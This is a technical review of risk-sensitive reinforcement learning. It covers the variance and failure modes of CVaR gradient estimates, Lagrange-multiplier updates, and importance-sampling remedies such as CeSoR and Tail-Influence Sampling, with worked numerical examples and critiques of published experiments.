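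Chow and Ghavamzadeh's earlier formula, intended for an agent that follows its policy, errs in the opposite direction. It adds $\eta-\ell$ at all 21 samples but $(C-\eta)^+/\varepsilon$ only once. For the ten costs from before (0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 20), with $\eta = 5$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\ell = 10$, the CVaR is 14, which exceeds $\ell$, so $\lambda$ should rise. But the average excess over $\eta$, divided by $\varepsilon$, is 9, so the update per step averages $-5 + 9/21 \approx -4.6$ and $\lambda$ falls.

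Updating $\lambda$ once per episode by $\eta - \ell + (C-\eta)^+/\varepsilon$, as Chow and Ghavamzadeh do in their semi-trajectory algorithm, avoids both errors. The text of the later paper says that $\lambda$ changes only at the end of the trajectory, but the pseudo-code updates it at every step. An implementation should follow the text.

The policy update has the same sampling problem. Chow and colleagues say that in this update it affects all discounted actor-critic methods of this type, not just those for CVaR, and they list a proof for ordinary sampling as future work. The difficulty largely goes away without discounting. Their actor-critic algorithm for chance constraints uses $\gamma = 1$ and updates at the end of each episode, and their proof sketch covers samples from ordinary episodes.

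### The late penalty, and policies that ignore it

Learning would be slow even with perfect theoretical guarantees. The reward arrives at every step, but the penalty arrives only at the end, and once $\eta$ is close to VaR it is zero in about 95% of episodes at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) also describes the reward in Bäuerle and Ott's construction as sparse. One-step updates then propagate the penalty backwards slowly. If the critic were a lookup table that started at zero, an overshoot at step 20 would need at least 20 further episodes to affect the estimate at the start. Later methods penalize the overshoot as it accumulates, which removes much of the delay.

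Many later methods use policies that depend only on the current state and not on the allowance. Luo and Delage list five papers from 2015 to 2025 that optimise CVaR with such policies, and they do the same, citing simplicity and good results in practice. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) uses such a policy under a CVaR constraint. It starts from Chow and colleagues' Lagrangian but replaces their direct policy update, which it calls fragile in practice, with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and a lower-variance, critic-based advantage estimate. PPO limits how much the policy changes in one update.

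How much reward a policy loses by ignoring the allowance depends on the task. In the two-step example, the best expected reward falls from 0.54 to 0.08, but I built that example to make the gap large. The loss should be small if most of what happened can be inferred from the current state, or if past costs vary little between episodes. For example, a walking robot that has stumbled is usually still off balance, which is visible in its state. But the critic can't predict the excess from the state alone, even for a policy that ignores the allowance.

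Another way to avoid tracking accumulated cost is to change the constraint. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) limits the CVaR of the per-step cost, such as a robot's velocity, over all the steps that the policy visits. The excess over the threshold $\eta$ is then a separate penalty at each step, so ordinary rewards and an ordinary critic are enough. But this doesn't limit the total cost, because a hundred steps that cost 1 each have a per-step CVaR of 1, the same as a single such step. The penalty is also still sparse, since few steps exceed the threshold.

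### Results on the stopping problem

Chow and colleagues ran both algorithms on the same buyer's problem as before.

| Actor-critic training | Mean cost | Standard deviation | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.113 | 0.607 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| CVaR constraint, finite-difference $\eta$ | 1.326 | 0.322 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
| CVaR constraint, end-of-episode $\eta$ | 1.343 | 0.346 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
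| Chance constraint | 1.817 | 0.753 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

The finite-difference version lowered CVaR by 36% and raised the mean cost by 19%. This is a much better trade-off than that of the trajectory-based algorithm, which had a mean cost of 1.997 and a CVaR of 2.000. Both policies are well within the CVaR limit of 3, so the actor-critic policy is the better solution to the constrained problem. The chance-constrained policy has a VaR of 2.3, which meets the limit, but its CVaR is higher than that of the unconstrained policy.

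I don't think the allowance caused the improvement, though. Before the purchase, the buyer pays only 0.1 per step of waiting, so the accumulated cost depends only on time, which is already part of the state. The allowance therefore adds no information, and the improvement must come from the critic or from better luck with local optima.

At least one figure in the row for the end-of-episode version is wrong. The reported mean is 1.343, but a mean can't exceed 95% of VaR plus 5% of CVaR, which is 1.336 here.

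In Chow and Ghavamzadeh's earlier experiment, the actor-critic algorithms did worse than the trajectory-based one, the reverse of the later paper's result. On their version of the task, the finite-difference algorithm lowered CVaR from 2.648 to 2.387 and the end-of-episode algorithm lowered it to 2.389, while the mean cost rose by less than 2% in both cases. The share of trajectories at or above the limit changed little, from 2.9% to 3.1% and 2.6% respectively. The trajectory-based algorithm reached a CVaR of 1.762 with a lower mean cost than either.

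### The advertisement experiment

In the advertising task, the simulator describes each visitor by 31 numbers, and the agent picks one of four classes of advertisement at each of 15 steps. Each click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.98$. Past clicks vary from visitor to visitor, unlike the waiting costs in the stopping problem, so the allowance can give the agent new information.

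The reported tail averages fit the lowest 95% of visitors rather than the lowest 5%, and the VaR values are consistent with this reading. If that reading is right, the average for the top 5% can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Mean clicks | Lowest 95% of visitors | Top 5% (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-based, no constraint | 0.396 | 0.037 | 7.2 |
| Trajectory-based, CVaR constraint | 0.287 | 0.126 | 3.3 |
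| Actor-critic, no constraint | 0.581 | 0 | 11.6 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint | 0.253 | 0.137 | 2.5 |

Without a constraint, the actor-critic policy produced the most clicks, all from at most one visitor in twenty. Those visitors clicked almost every time, since 15 clicks are worth only 13.1 after discounting. The constraint spread the clicks across more visitors but cut the mean by 56%, compared with 28% for the trajectory-based algorithm. The constrained actor-critic policy also produced fewer clicks than the constrained trajectory-based one, even though it could use the allowance. Only one trained policy is reported per method, so it's hard to tell whether this was a weakness of the algorithm or an unlucky run.

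## Why only the worst trajectories carry signal

One trained policy per method is weak evidence partly because each CVaR update depends on few trajectories. A trajectory's score has weight $(C-\eta)^+/(\varepsilon N)$ in the gradient estimate, so with $\eta$ at VaR only about $\varepsilon N$ of the $N$ trajectories contribute. In the Tetris experiment, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $N = 1000$, 950 games of each batch only helped to locate the quantile. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $N = 200$, the tail contains two games, and GCVaR gives zero weight to the one at the quantile, so a single game determines the update.

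Tangri and Calliess call the number of contributing trajectories the effective sample size. If $\eta$ is fixed in advance, this number varies from batch to batch. In the first case, it is 50 give or take 7. In the second case, 13% of batches have no trajectory above VaR, so their gradient estimate is zero.

### How noisy the estimates are

Noise matters only relative to the quantity we want to estimate. The relative variance of an estimate is its variance divided by the squared magnitude of the true value. When the relative variance is 1, the estimate's standard deviation equals the magnitude of the true value.

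Let $X = (C-\eta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$ for a trajectory in the tail. Each trajectory adds $X/\varepsilon$ to the average with probability $\varepsilon$, and zero otherwise. Write $m$ for the mean of $X$ over the tail and $S$ for the mean of $\|X\|^2$ over the tail. The expected contribution is $\varepsilon \cdot m/\varepsilon = m$, the true gradient. The expected squared contribution is $\varepsilon \cdot S/\varepsilon^2 = S/\varepsilon$. The variance of an average over $N$ trajectories is therefore $(S/\varepsilon - \|m\|^2)/N$, and dividing by $\|m\|^2$ gives

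$$\text{relative variance} = \frac{K}{\varepsilon N} - \frac{1}{N}, \qquad K = \frac{S}{\|m\|^2}.$$

The mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, so $K \ge 1$ and the relative variance is at least $(1-\varepsilon)/(\varepsilon N)$ whenever the true gradient isn't zero. If $K$ stays bounded as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the relative variance is of order $1/(\varepsilon N)$.

The constraint value $F - \ell$ needs one more factor. Its random part is the average excess, so $X$ is now just $C - \eta$ and $m$ is the gap between CVaR and VaR. But the quantity to estimate is the distance from the limit, which gives

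$$\text{relative variance} = \left(\frac{m}{F-\ell}\right)^2\left(\frac{K}{\varepsilon N} - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Tangri and Calliess prove the order $1/(\varepsilon N)$ for both quantities under these assumptions:

- The trajectories are independent, the estimates use no critic, and $\eta$ is the true VaR.
- Costs are never negative, $\ell$ and VaR are positive, and no single outcome with positive probability lies exactly at VaR.
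- $K$ stays below a fixed bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.
- For the constraint value, the distance from the limit stays in proportion to $m$.

The last assumption can fail in either direction. If the cost has a maximum, VaR approaches it as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and the gap $m$ goes to zero. For a cost spread evenly between 0 and 1, at a fixed distance from the limit, the relative variance of the constraint value falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$ instead of rising. The relative variance of the gradient still rises. At the limit, the relative variance of the constraint value is infinite because the true value of $F - \ell$ is zero. Constrained training usually aims for this point, so near the end of training the absolute noise in $F$ is more informative than the relative variance.

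The exponentially distributed cost with mean $\theta = 1$, used earlier to measure the bias of GCVaR, gives concrete numbers for the gradient:

| Gradient | Relative variance | Trajectories for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, with the mean as baseline | $8/N$ | 800 |
| CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $69/N$ | 6,900 |
| CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $296/N$ | 29,600 |

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, say that sample efficiency falls by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, which would be 20 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Here, the same precision takes nearly nine times as many episodes rather than 20, because the CVaR gradient is four times as large as the gradient of the mean.

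Subtracting a constant from the weights of all trajectories would give the low-cost ones a nonzero weight too. In this example, the best constant lowers $69/N$ to $49/N$. But an excellent low-cost episode would still get the same weight as a mediocre one.

### Violation counts and mean-variance bounds

An algorithm with a chance constraint can count violations directly, with each trajectory contributing 1 if its cost exceeds $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. The effective sample size is then $pN$, where $p$ is the probability of a violation. By the same derivation, the relative variance of the constraint value is of order $1/(pN)$ as long as $p$ stays a fixed fraction of $\varepsilon$. A policy that meets the chance constraint has $p \le \varepsilon$, so the count uses no more trajectories than CVaR does, and usually fewer. Making the policy safer lowers $p$, which leaves fewer violations to learn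 from.

The stricter condition $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon} \le \ell$ uses only the mean and standard deviation of the cost. Every trajectory with a positive cost contributes to both, so the effective sample size is $fN$, where $f$ is the probability that a trajectory has a positive cost. Tangri and Calliess derive a relative variance of order $1/(fN)$, which doesn't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and build a training algorithm on it. They also assume that the mean and mean-square terms in the constraint don't nearly cancel.

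The advantage over CVaR depends on how common costs are. Take $N = 1000$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $p = 0.01$:

| Estimate | Contributing trajectories if every episode has a cost | If 2% of episodes have a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Violation count | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR | 50 | 20 |
| Mean and variance | 1,000 | 20 |

An energy cost accrues at every step, so the fraction $f$ of trajectories with nonzero cost is close to 1 and the mean-variance estimate uses the whole batch. With rare collisions, $f$ can be below $\varepsilon$. VaR is then zero and the excess over VaR is the whole cost, so the mean-variance estimate uses the same trajectories as the CVaR estimate and no longer has the advantage of using more of the batch.

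Heavy tails can also reverse the comparison. The variance of the squared cost depends on the fourth power of the cost, while the variance of the CVaR estimate depends only on the square. If the probability of a cost above $c$ falls like $1/c^3$, the variance of the squared cost is infinite but the variance of the CVaR estimate is finite. Assuming a bounded $K$ rules this out. Both variances are finite when episodes have limited length and bounded costs, but the constant omitted from $1/(fN)$ can be very large.

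Tangri and Calliess checked the predictions on IcyLake, a 4-by-4 grid that the agent must cross, with a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. Over 30 random seeds, the relative variance of the violation count and of CVaR grew as $\varepsilon$ shrank, while that of the mean-variance bound stayed flat. This held for both the constraint value and its gradient. They plot the curves without giving numbers in the text, so the check supports the direction of the effect more than the exact rate. The experiment also goes beyond the theory, because all three learners used critics and the costs are whole numbers, which generally puts positive probability exactly at VaR.

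### Error in the estimated quantile

The analysis above takes VaR as known, but an algorithm has to estimate it, with a typical error of order $1/\sqrt N$. This error hardly affects the constraint value, because $F$ is flat in $\eta$ at its minimum. In the exponential example, VaR is about 3 and CVaR about 4. With 1,000 trajectories, the sample quantile is typically off by 0.14. Overstating $\eta$ by that amount raises $F$ by only 0.01, whereas the sampling noise in $F$ is 0.2.

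The gradient is more sensitive, and the same error in $\eta$ lowers it by 10%. Errors in the two directions largely cancel over many batches, so the bias of GCVaR is only 1.7% at this batch size. Noise is a bigger problem here, with a standard deviation of 26% of the gradient when $\eta$ is the true VaR. Estimating $\eta$ from the same batch reduces this to about 23%, because a batch with unusually many high costs also has a higher threshold. Larger batches reduce both bias and noise.

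### Blindness to success

Larger batches don't help with what Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. The agent may complete some episodes very well, but if these never fall in the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction, the update has no term that makes them more likely.

Suppose an agent chooses between three routes. Route A costs between 30 and 50, B between 15 and 25, and C between 0 and 10. If the agent takes A in 10% of episodes, the worst 5% all come from A. The update makes A less likely, and the lost probability goes to B and C in proportion to how often the agent already takes them. The update does not raise C's probability relative to B's until A is rare enough that some of the worst 5% come from B. The agent can still learn by eliminating the worst behaviour first, but it learns slowly. Luo and Delage likewise describe blindness to success mainly as a cause of slow learning.

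Greenberg and colleagues built a maze in which learning stops altogether. The agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The short path crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard imposes an exponentially distributed penalty with a mean of 32 points. The long path avoids the zone.

The cost here is minus the total score, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Of the three possible strategies, the short path has the best average, but the guard's penalties average 76 in the worst 5% of episodes, so its CVaR is above 60 even after subtracting the 16 points for reaching the target. Never reaching the target or the guard costs 32 in every episode. The long path costs at most 16, so it has the lowest CVaR.

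GCVaR failed to learn the long path, although the agent took it in up to half of the 400 episodes in a batch. None of those episodes was among the worst 20. In most updates, none of the worst 20 reached the guard or the target, and each had a cost of exactly 32. Starting from a policy trained with the ordinary gradient didn't help, since that policy favours the short path. The maze was designed to provoke this failure, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

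### When the tail is flat

The maze agent stopped learning because its tail was flat, meaning its worst episodes all had the same cost and the update had no differences to compare. This is a separate problem from blindness. When the worst episodes differ in cost, the update can at least make the highest-cost ones less likely.

If ten trajectories have costs 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 20, 20, 20, 20 and 20, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, then VaR is 20. The five trajectories with costs below VaR have weight zero. The other five also have weight zero because their excess over VaR is $20 - 20 = 0$, so the whole gradient estimate is zero.

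This happens because CVaR itself is flat here, as it was with the earlier cost of 0 or 1, and not because of sampling error. CVaR starts to fall only when fewer than 20% of episodes have a cost of 20, whereas the mean cost falls with every failure the agent avoids.

Flat tails arise easily, for example from a fixed penalty for a crash or from a cost per step combined with a time limit. The maze uses the latter, and at one stage of training up to 90% of episodes ended with the same cost of 32. Greenberg and colleagues note that convergence proofs for CVaR gradients often assume continuous rewards and so don't account for this problem.

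They also bound the chance of escaping by luck. Suppose the worst $\beta$ fraction of episodes all have the same cost, with $\beta > \varepsilon$. GCVaR gets a nonzero gradient only if the batch happens to contain so few of these episodes that its estimated quantile falls below their cost. As long as that doesn't happen, the policy doesn't change, and the next batch faces the same odds. Over $n$ updates the probability of at least one escape is at most

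$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\varepsilon)^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $N = 400$, the probability of escape is below $10^{-7}$ even over a million updates. A larger batch makes escape less likely because it estimates the quantile more accurately. Momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward, keeps the policy moving for a while after the gradient vanishes, but this wasn't enough in the maze. Greenberg and colleagues point out that the earlier gradients had led the policy to the flat tail.

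Their remedy starts training with a tail fraction of 1 and lowers it gradually, while sampling dangerous conditions more often.

### What a constraint changes

In a constrained problem, the policy update has a reward term as well as the tail term. The reward term uses all $N$ trajectories, so the agent also learns from successful episodes. If the guard's payment were the only cost in the maze and everything else counted as reward, every arrival at the target would reinforce the route taken, and the penalty would only have to make the short path less attractive. This should be easier to learn than minimising the CVaR of the total score.

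However, a flat tail is more dangerous when CVaR is a constraint than when it is the objective. When the CVaR gradient vanishes, a policy trained only on CVaR stays where it is, but under a constraint the reward term keeps changing the policy with nothing to oppose it, as in the earlier one-decision example.

The few tail trajectories also determine how $\lambda$ changes. Suppose the exponential cost has a CVaR of 4 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the limit is 4.5, so the policy is safe and $\lambda$ should fall. With 100 trajectories and $\eta$ at the true VaR, the estimate of $F$ has a standard deviation of 0.62, which is larger than the margin of 0.5, and $\lambda$ moves the wrong way in about a fifth of batches. With 1,000 trajectories, it does so in about 1%. Small steps average out much of this noise. With a step size of 0.01 and 100 trajectories per batch, 100 updates lower $\lambda$ by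 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06, as long as $\lambda$ stays above zero. However, small steps also make $\lambda$ respond more slowly when the policy becomes unsafe.

Averaging works less well for rare disasters. If one episode in a thousand costs 1,000, it adds about 20 to CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. But 90% of batches of 100 contain no such episode, and $\lambda$ may fall after each of those batches. When a batch contains one, the episode adds about 200 to the estimate, ten times its true effect.

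When $\lambda$ reaches zero, the tail term drops out of the policy update, leaving an ordinary policy gradient for the reward. This is correct while the constraint is slack. But the update then does not penalize unsafe behavior until the estimate of $F$ exceeds the limit and raises $\lambda$ again, which can happen late when the batch is small.

A large $\lambda$ doesn't make up for a poor tail estimate, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor, and a zero gradient stays zero. Tangri and Calliess saw something like this on IcyLake with CPPO, a version of PPO with a CVaR constraint. In all 12 settings they tried at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, between 32% and 37% of episodes exceeded the limit, and raising $\lambda$ to its cap made no difference. They conclude that the CVaR penalty gave the policy no usable gradient. They don't say whether the tail was flat or had too few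 episodes, but the batches were small. Each update used 1,000 steps, and a crossing takes at least six if the start and the goal are in opposite corners. An update would then contain at most about 170 complete crossings, with about three in the worst 2%.

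## Drawing more samples from the tail

When a batch has too few tail trajectories, as on IcyLake, one remedy in a simulator is to make bad luck more common. Importance sampling draws trajectories from a proposal, a distribution under which bad outcomes occur often, and corrects for the change with weights. If a trajectory has probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ in the real task and $q(\tau)$ under the proposal, its weight is

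$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

If the proposal distribution makes an outcome four times as likely, that outcome gets a quarter of the weight, so the weighted averages have the same expected value as ordinary averages over samples from the original distribution.

### Reweighting the gradient and the quantile

The weights enter the CVaR gradient as one more factor:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,(C_i-\hat\eta)^+\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau_i).$$

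The score is still computed from the real task's distribution $p_\theta$, not from the proposal. The quantile estimate also has to use the weights, because the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction of the proposal's trajectories lies much too far out in the tail. Tamar and colleagues sort the trajectories from highest cost to lowest, add up $w_i/N$ in that order, and use the cost at which the total reaches $\varepsilon$ as $\hat\eta$.

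Take the ten equally likely costs again (0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 20), with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a CVaR of 14. Let the proposal draw 8 and 20 with probability 0.25 each and share the other half equally among the remaining eight outcomes. The weights are $0.1/0.25 = 0.4$ for 8 and 20, and $0.1/0.0625 = 1.6$ for the rest. A batch of eight might look like this:

| Cost | Weight | Running total of $w_i/N$ |
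|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 5, 3, 2, 1 | 1.6 each | 0.40 to 1.00 |

The total weight reaches 0.2 at a cost of 8, so $\hat\eta = 8$. The two trajectories that cost 20 each exceed $\hat\eta$ by 12, so the CVaR estimate is $8 + (0.05 \times 12 + 0.05 \times 12)/0.2 = 14$. Without weights, the quantile would be the second-highest cost, which is 20, and the CVaR estimate would also be 20.

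The paper's pseudo-code leaves out the division by $N$ that the equation in the text includes. Without the division, the running total in the example would be 0.4 after the first trajectory, $\hat\eta$ would be 20, and the gradient estimate would be zero. An implementation should follow the equation.

With the threshold fixed at the true VaR of 5, the proposal lowers the variance of the estimated tail average from 504 to 153 per trajectory. Drawing only the costs 8 and 20, with equal probability, would lower it to 36. Greenberg and colleagues prove that, when VaR is known, sampling exactly from the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction cuts the variance of the CVaR gradient estimate to at most $\varepsilon$ times its ordinary value. For the exponential cost at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a 10% standard error would then take about 250 trajectories instead of 6,900. A real sampler won't achieve this, because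 that would require knowing in advance which trajectories end up in the tail. Such sampling would also produce no costs below VaR, so the samples couldn't be used to estimate VaR itself.

### When the weights explode

A proposal that oversamples the wrong outcomes makes the estimate worse than ordinary sampling would. Suppose we draw the outcome that costs 8 half the time, but the outcome that costs 20 only 1% of the time. A trajectory that costs 20 then has a weight of 10, and the variance is about 5,500, eleven times that of ordinary sampling. In batches of 100, 37% contain no cost of 20, and with the threshold at 5, the CVaR estimate from those batches is about 6.5 instead of 14. If the proposal never draws the cost of 20, more data won't correct the error.

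Long episodes cause a separate problem because a trajectory's weight is a product with one factor per altered step. Suppose a drone flies for 100 steps, a gust hits at each step with probability 0.1, and the proposal raises this to 0.2. Each gust multiplies the weight by 0.5 and each calm step multiplies it by 1.125, so a flight without any gusts has a weight of about 130,000. The average squared weight is about 430, so 1,000 weighted flights estimate an average over all flights about as precisely as two flights sampled at the original gust probability.

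The tail estimate may still be accurate. If every gust adds the same cost, the worst 5% of flights have 15 gusts or more, and their weights are all below 0.7. The very large weights belong to calm flights, which don't contribute to the CVaR gradient. But if only a gust at one step does damage, the other 99 steps multiply the weight by random factors unrelated to the damage, and the variance of the estimated damage is more than 200 times that of ordinary sampling. Raising the gust probability at that step alone would have cut the variance to less than half that of ordinary sampling.

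### The altered Tetris simulator

For their test with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $N = 200$, Tamar and colleagues changed the simulator's transition probabilities and kept the policy's own move probabilities:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) \;\propto\; P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\omega \hat V(s')}.$$

Here $\hat V(s')$ is a rough estimate of the next position's value, taken from the policy's move scores, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the simulator is biased towards bad positions. The randomness in Tetris comes from the next piece, so this simulator deals awkward pieces more often. For example, if two equally likely pieces led to positions with estimated values of 10 and 5, $\omega = 0.2$ would change their probabilities to 0.27 and 0.73. Tamar and colleagues chose $\omega$ to minimise an estimate of the gradient's variance on games played with the initial policy.

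Training converged more than twice as fast as with plain GCVaR. This result comes from one comparison on one game, and the paper reports neither $\omega$ nor the spread of the weights, although each weight can be a product of up to 1,000 ratios. The method also needs a simulator whose transition probabilities we know and can change.

### CeSoR: harder conditions and a gradual tail

Greenberg and colleagues solved the guarded maze with CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk), which changes the conditions of an episode, such as whether a guard is present and how much the guard charges. Let $x$ be these conditions and $D_{\phi_0}$ their real distribution. The sampler instead draws $x$ from $D_\phi$, which has adjustable parameters $\phi$, and the weight is $D_{\phi_0}(x)/D_\phi(x)$. The rest of the episode follows the usual probabilities, so it adds no further ratios.

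The sampler doesn't know which conditions are dangerous, so it learns this with the cross-entropy method, a general technique for simulating rare events. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw some conditions, usually for 20% of the batch, from the real distribution $D_{\phi_0}$, and the rest from $D_\phi$. Run the current policy under all of them.
2. Estimate VaR from the episodes with real conditions.
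3. Select the episodes that cost at least this much. If that would be too few, lower the threshold to the level that the worst 20% of the episodes from $D_\phi$ reach.
4. Refit $\phi$ to the conditions of the selected episodes, using their weights.
5. Update the policy with the weighted CVaR gradient.

The guard is normally present in 20% of episodes. If three quarters of the selected episodes in the first batch had a guard, the sampler would raise the probability of a guard from 0.2 to 0.75. If we ignore the payment, which has its own ratio, later episodes with a guard would have a weight of $0.2/0.75 \approx 0.27$, and those without one would have a weight of $0.8/0.25 = 3.2$.

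The episodes with real conditions also cover conditions that may become the worst ones as the policy improves. A sampler that had stopped drawing those conditions could not detect the change. But in a batch of 400, only 80 episodes have real conditions and determine the quantile, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ there is a 45% chance that none of the 80 is in the true worst 1%.

Greenberg and colleagues clip the weights to between 0.2 and 5, which prevents very large weights but introduces bias. If the sampler makes a condition 20 times as common, its weight should be 0.05, but clipping raises it to 0.2, so the condition counts four times as much as it should.

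The other half of CeSoR is a schedule for the tail fraction. At update $m$ of $M$, the policy update uses

$$\varepsilon_m = \max\Big(\varepsilon,\; 1 - (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{m}{0.8M}\Big).$$

Training starts by optimizing the average over all episodes, then lowers $\varepsilon_m$ steadily until it reaches $\varepsilon$ after 80% of the updates. In the maze, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 250 updates, $\varepsilon_m$ is 0.525 at update 100 and 0.05 from update 200 on. The policy can therefore learn from successful episodes early in training, which avoids blindness to success.

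Neither the sampler nor the schedule was enough on its own in the maze. With the sampler alone, the agent never learned from the long path, as with GCVaR. With the schedule alone, it learned the short path while $\varepsilon_m$ was still high, and it no longer tried the long path by the time the tail fraction had shrunk. With both, guards were common enough from the start to make the short path look bad on average.

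### What CeSoR achieved

In 2022, Greenberg and colleagues compared CeSoR with GCVaR and an ordinary policy gradient on three tasks, with 400 episodes per update. For the maze they added QR-DQN, which learns a distribution of returns for each action, in a version trained for CVaR. With cost defined as minus the score, the maze results were:

| Training | Mean cost | CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
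|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | −4 | 63 |
| GCVaR | 32 | 32 |
| QR-DQN trained for CVaR | 32 | 32 |
| CeSoR | −2 | 7 |

CeSoR gave up only 2 points of average score to reduce CVaR by 56.

In the second task, a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader picks one of five actions every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard with probability 0.002, so about 4% of episodes contain an emergency stop. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, CeSoR's CVaR was 28% lower than the baselines'. GCVaR had a worse CVaR than the ordinary policy gradient, which isn't designed to reduce it.

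In the third task, the agent rents servers to handle user requests, and a sudden peak in demand occurs about once in 72 episodes. CeSoR's CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ was 44% lower than the ordinary policy gradient's and 17% lower than GCVaR's. Its mean cost was 7% above the ordinary policy gradient's and 33% below GCVaR's. GCVaR always kept eight servers running, whereas CeSoR usually kept five and added more during a peak.

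This last task also showed how the choice of $D_\phi$ can limit the sampler. Ideally, most training episodes would have exactly one peak, but the binomial distribution that Greenberg and colleagues used can't make one peak likely without also producing episodes with several. CeSoR still did well when the sampler selected the worst 20% of episodes, the default, but the sampler failed at 30%. In the other two tasks, any share between 5% and 30% gave similar results.

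The published intervals and distributions show variation between episodes, not between training runs, so the percentages may differ if training is repeated. GCVaR's failure in the maze is better supported because the flat tail explains it.

### Who controls the randomness

Luo and Delage point out that CeSoR needs partial or full control over the environment's randomness. A simulator usually provides this control, and physical data collection can too. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operators choose where and at what hours it drives. An agent that learns from old records or from whichever customers arrive has no such control.

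Besides controlling the conditions, the designer must know how often each one really occurs, because the weights depend on those frequencies. If emergency stops occur with probability 0.002 and the designer enters 0.001, each stop gets half the weight it should, however many episodes the agent runs. The bad outcomes must also depend on the conditions. Once the maze agent had learned to avoid the guard, the guard's price no longer affected its cost, and the sampler drifted back to the real distribution.

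### Tail-Influence Sampling

A simulator that can restart from any chosen state allows more detailed control over sampling. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses such a simulator to estimate the CVaR of a fixed policy rather than to train a policy. The evaluator picks a state and an action, observes one random outcome, and repeats this until a budget of $N$ queries runs out. It then estimates the distribution of outcomes for each state–action pair and works backwards from the last step to estimate the distribution of the total cost. The problem is how to divide the queries among the pairs.

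For each pair $g$, the method computes an influence $\sigma_g$, which measures how much the CVaR estimate varies with a single observed outcome of that pair. If the policy can meet the same pair at several steps, the effects at all those steps add up before the method measures their variation. With $n_g$ queries for pair $g$, the mean squared error is approximately

$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g},$$

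which is lowest when $n_g$ is proportional to $\sigma_g$. For two pairs with influences 3 and 1 and a budget of 400, an equal split gives $9/200 + 1/200 = 0.05$, and a split of 300 to 100 gives $9/300 + 1/100 = 0.04$.

How often the policy visits a pair, or how much its cost varies, can be a poor guide to its influence. In an example by Bourigault and colleagues, restated in costs, a one-step task has ten equally likely pairs whose costs have the same mean and variance. The first costs 1 with probability 0.1 and 4/9 otherwise. Each of the other nine costs 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, VaR is 2/3, so only the first pair can exceed it. As the budget grows, the best allocation gives nearly all queries to that pair and has a tenth of the error of an equal split.

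The influences are unknown at first, so the method estimates them from a pilot that uses part of the budget to sample every pair equally. A pilot of 20 queries has about an 82% chance of missing an outcome that occurs with probability 0.01, and the pair that produces it may then get very few further queries. An anchored version averages the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the policy visits each pair. For large budgets, its error is at most twice the optimum.

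On CliffWalking, a slippery grid world with 149 pairs, the plain method's mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete episodes with the same total number of steps, and 41% lower than that of queries allocated by visit frequency. In a test where all pairs had equal influence, its error was four to five times that of an equal split. On multiple-choice questions that a language model answers and then reviews, the plain method had a higher error than an equal split for two of six models. The anchored version's error was 6% to 9% of the equal split's for all six.

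Sometimes CVaR needs no special allocation. If the cost exceeds its minimum $c_{\min}$ with probability below $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C] - (1-\varepsilon)\,c_{\min}}{\varepsilon},$$

so the best queries for the mean are also the best for CVaR. This fits the results on questions about financial reports, where errors were rare: a mean-based allocation with the same anchor did as well as or better than the tail-based one.

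### Using these methods under a constraint

Tamar et al., Greenberg et al. and Bourigault et al. ran their experiments without a CVaR constraint. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* proposes importance sampling for the constrained problem but includes no experiments. Because it assumes the transition probabilities are unknown, it suggests a heuristic that computes the importance-sampling ratios from the policies instead. The agent would gather data with a policy that takes risky actions more often. This requires no control over the environment, but it can't increase the frequency of bad outcomes that don't depend on the agent's actions.

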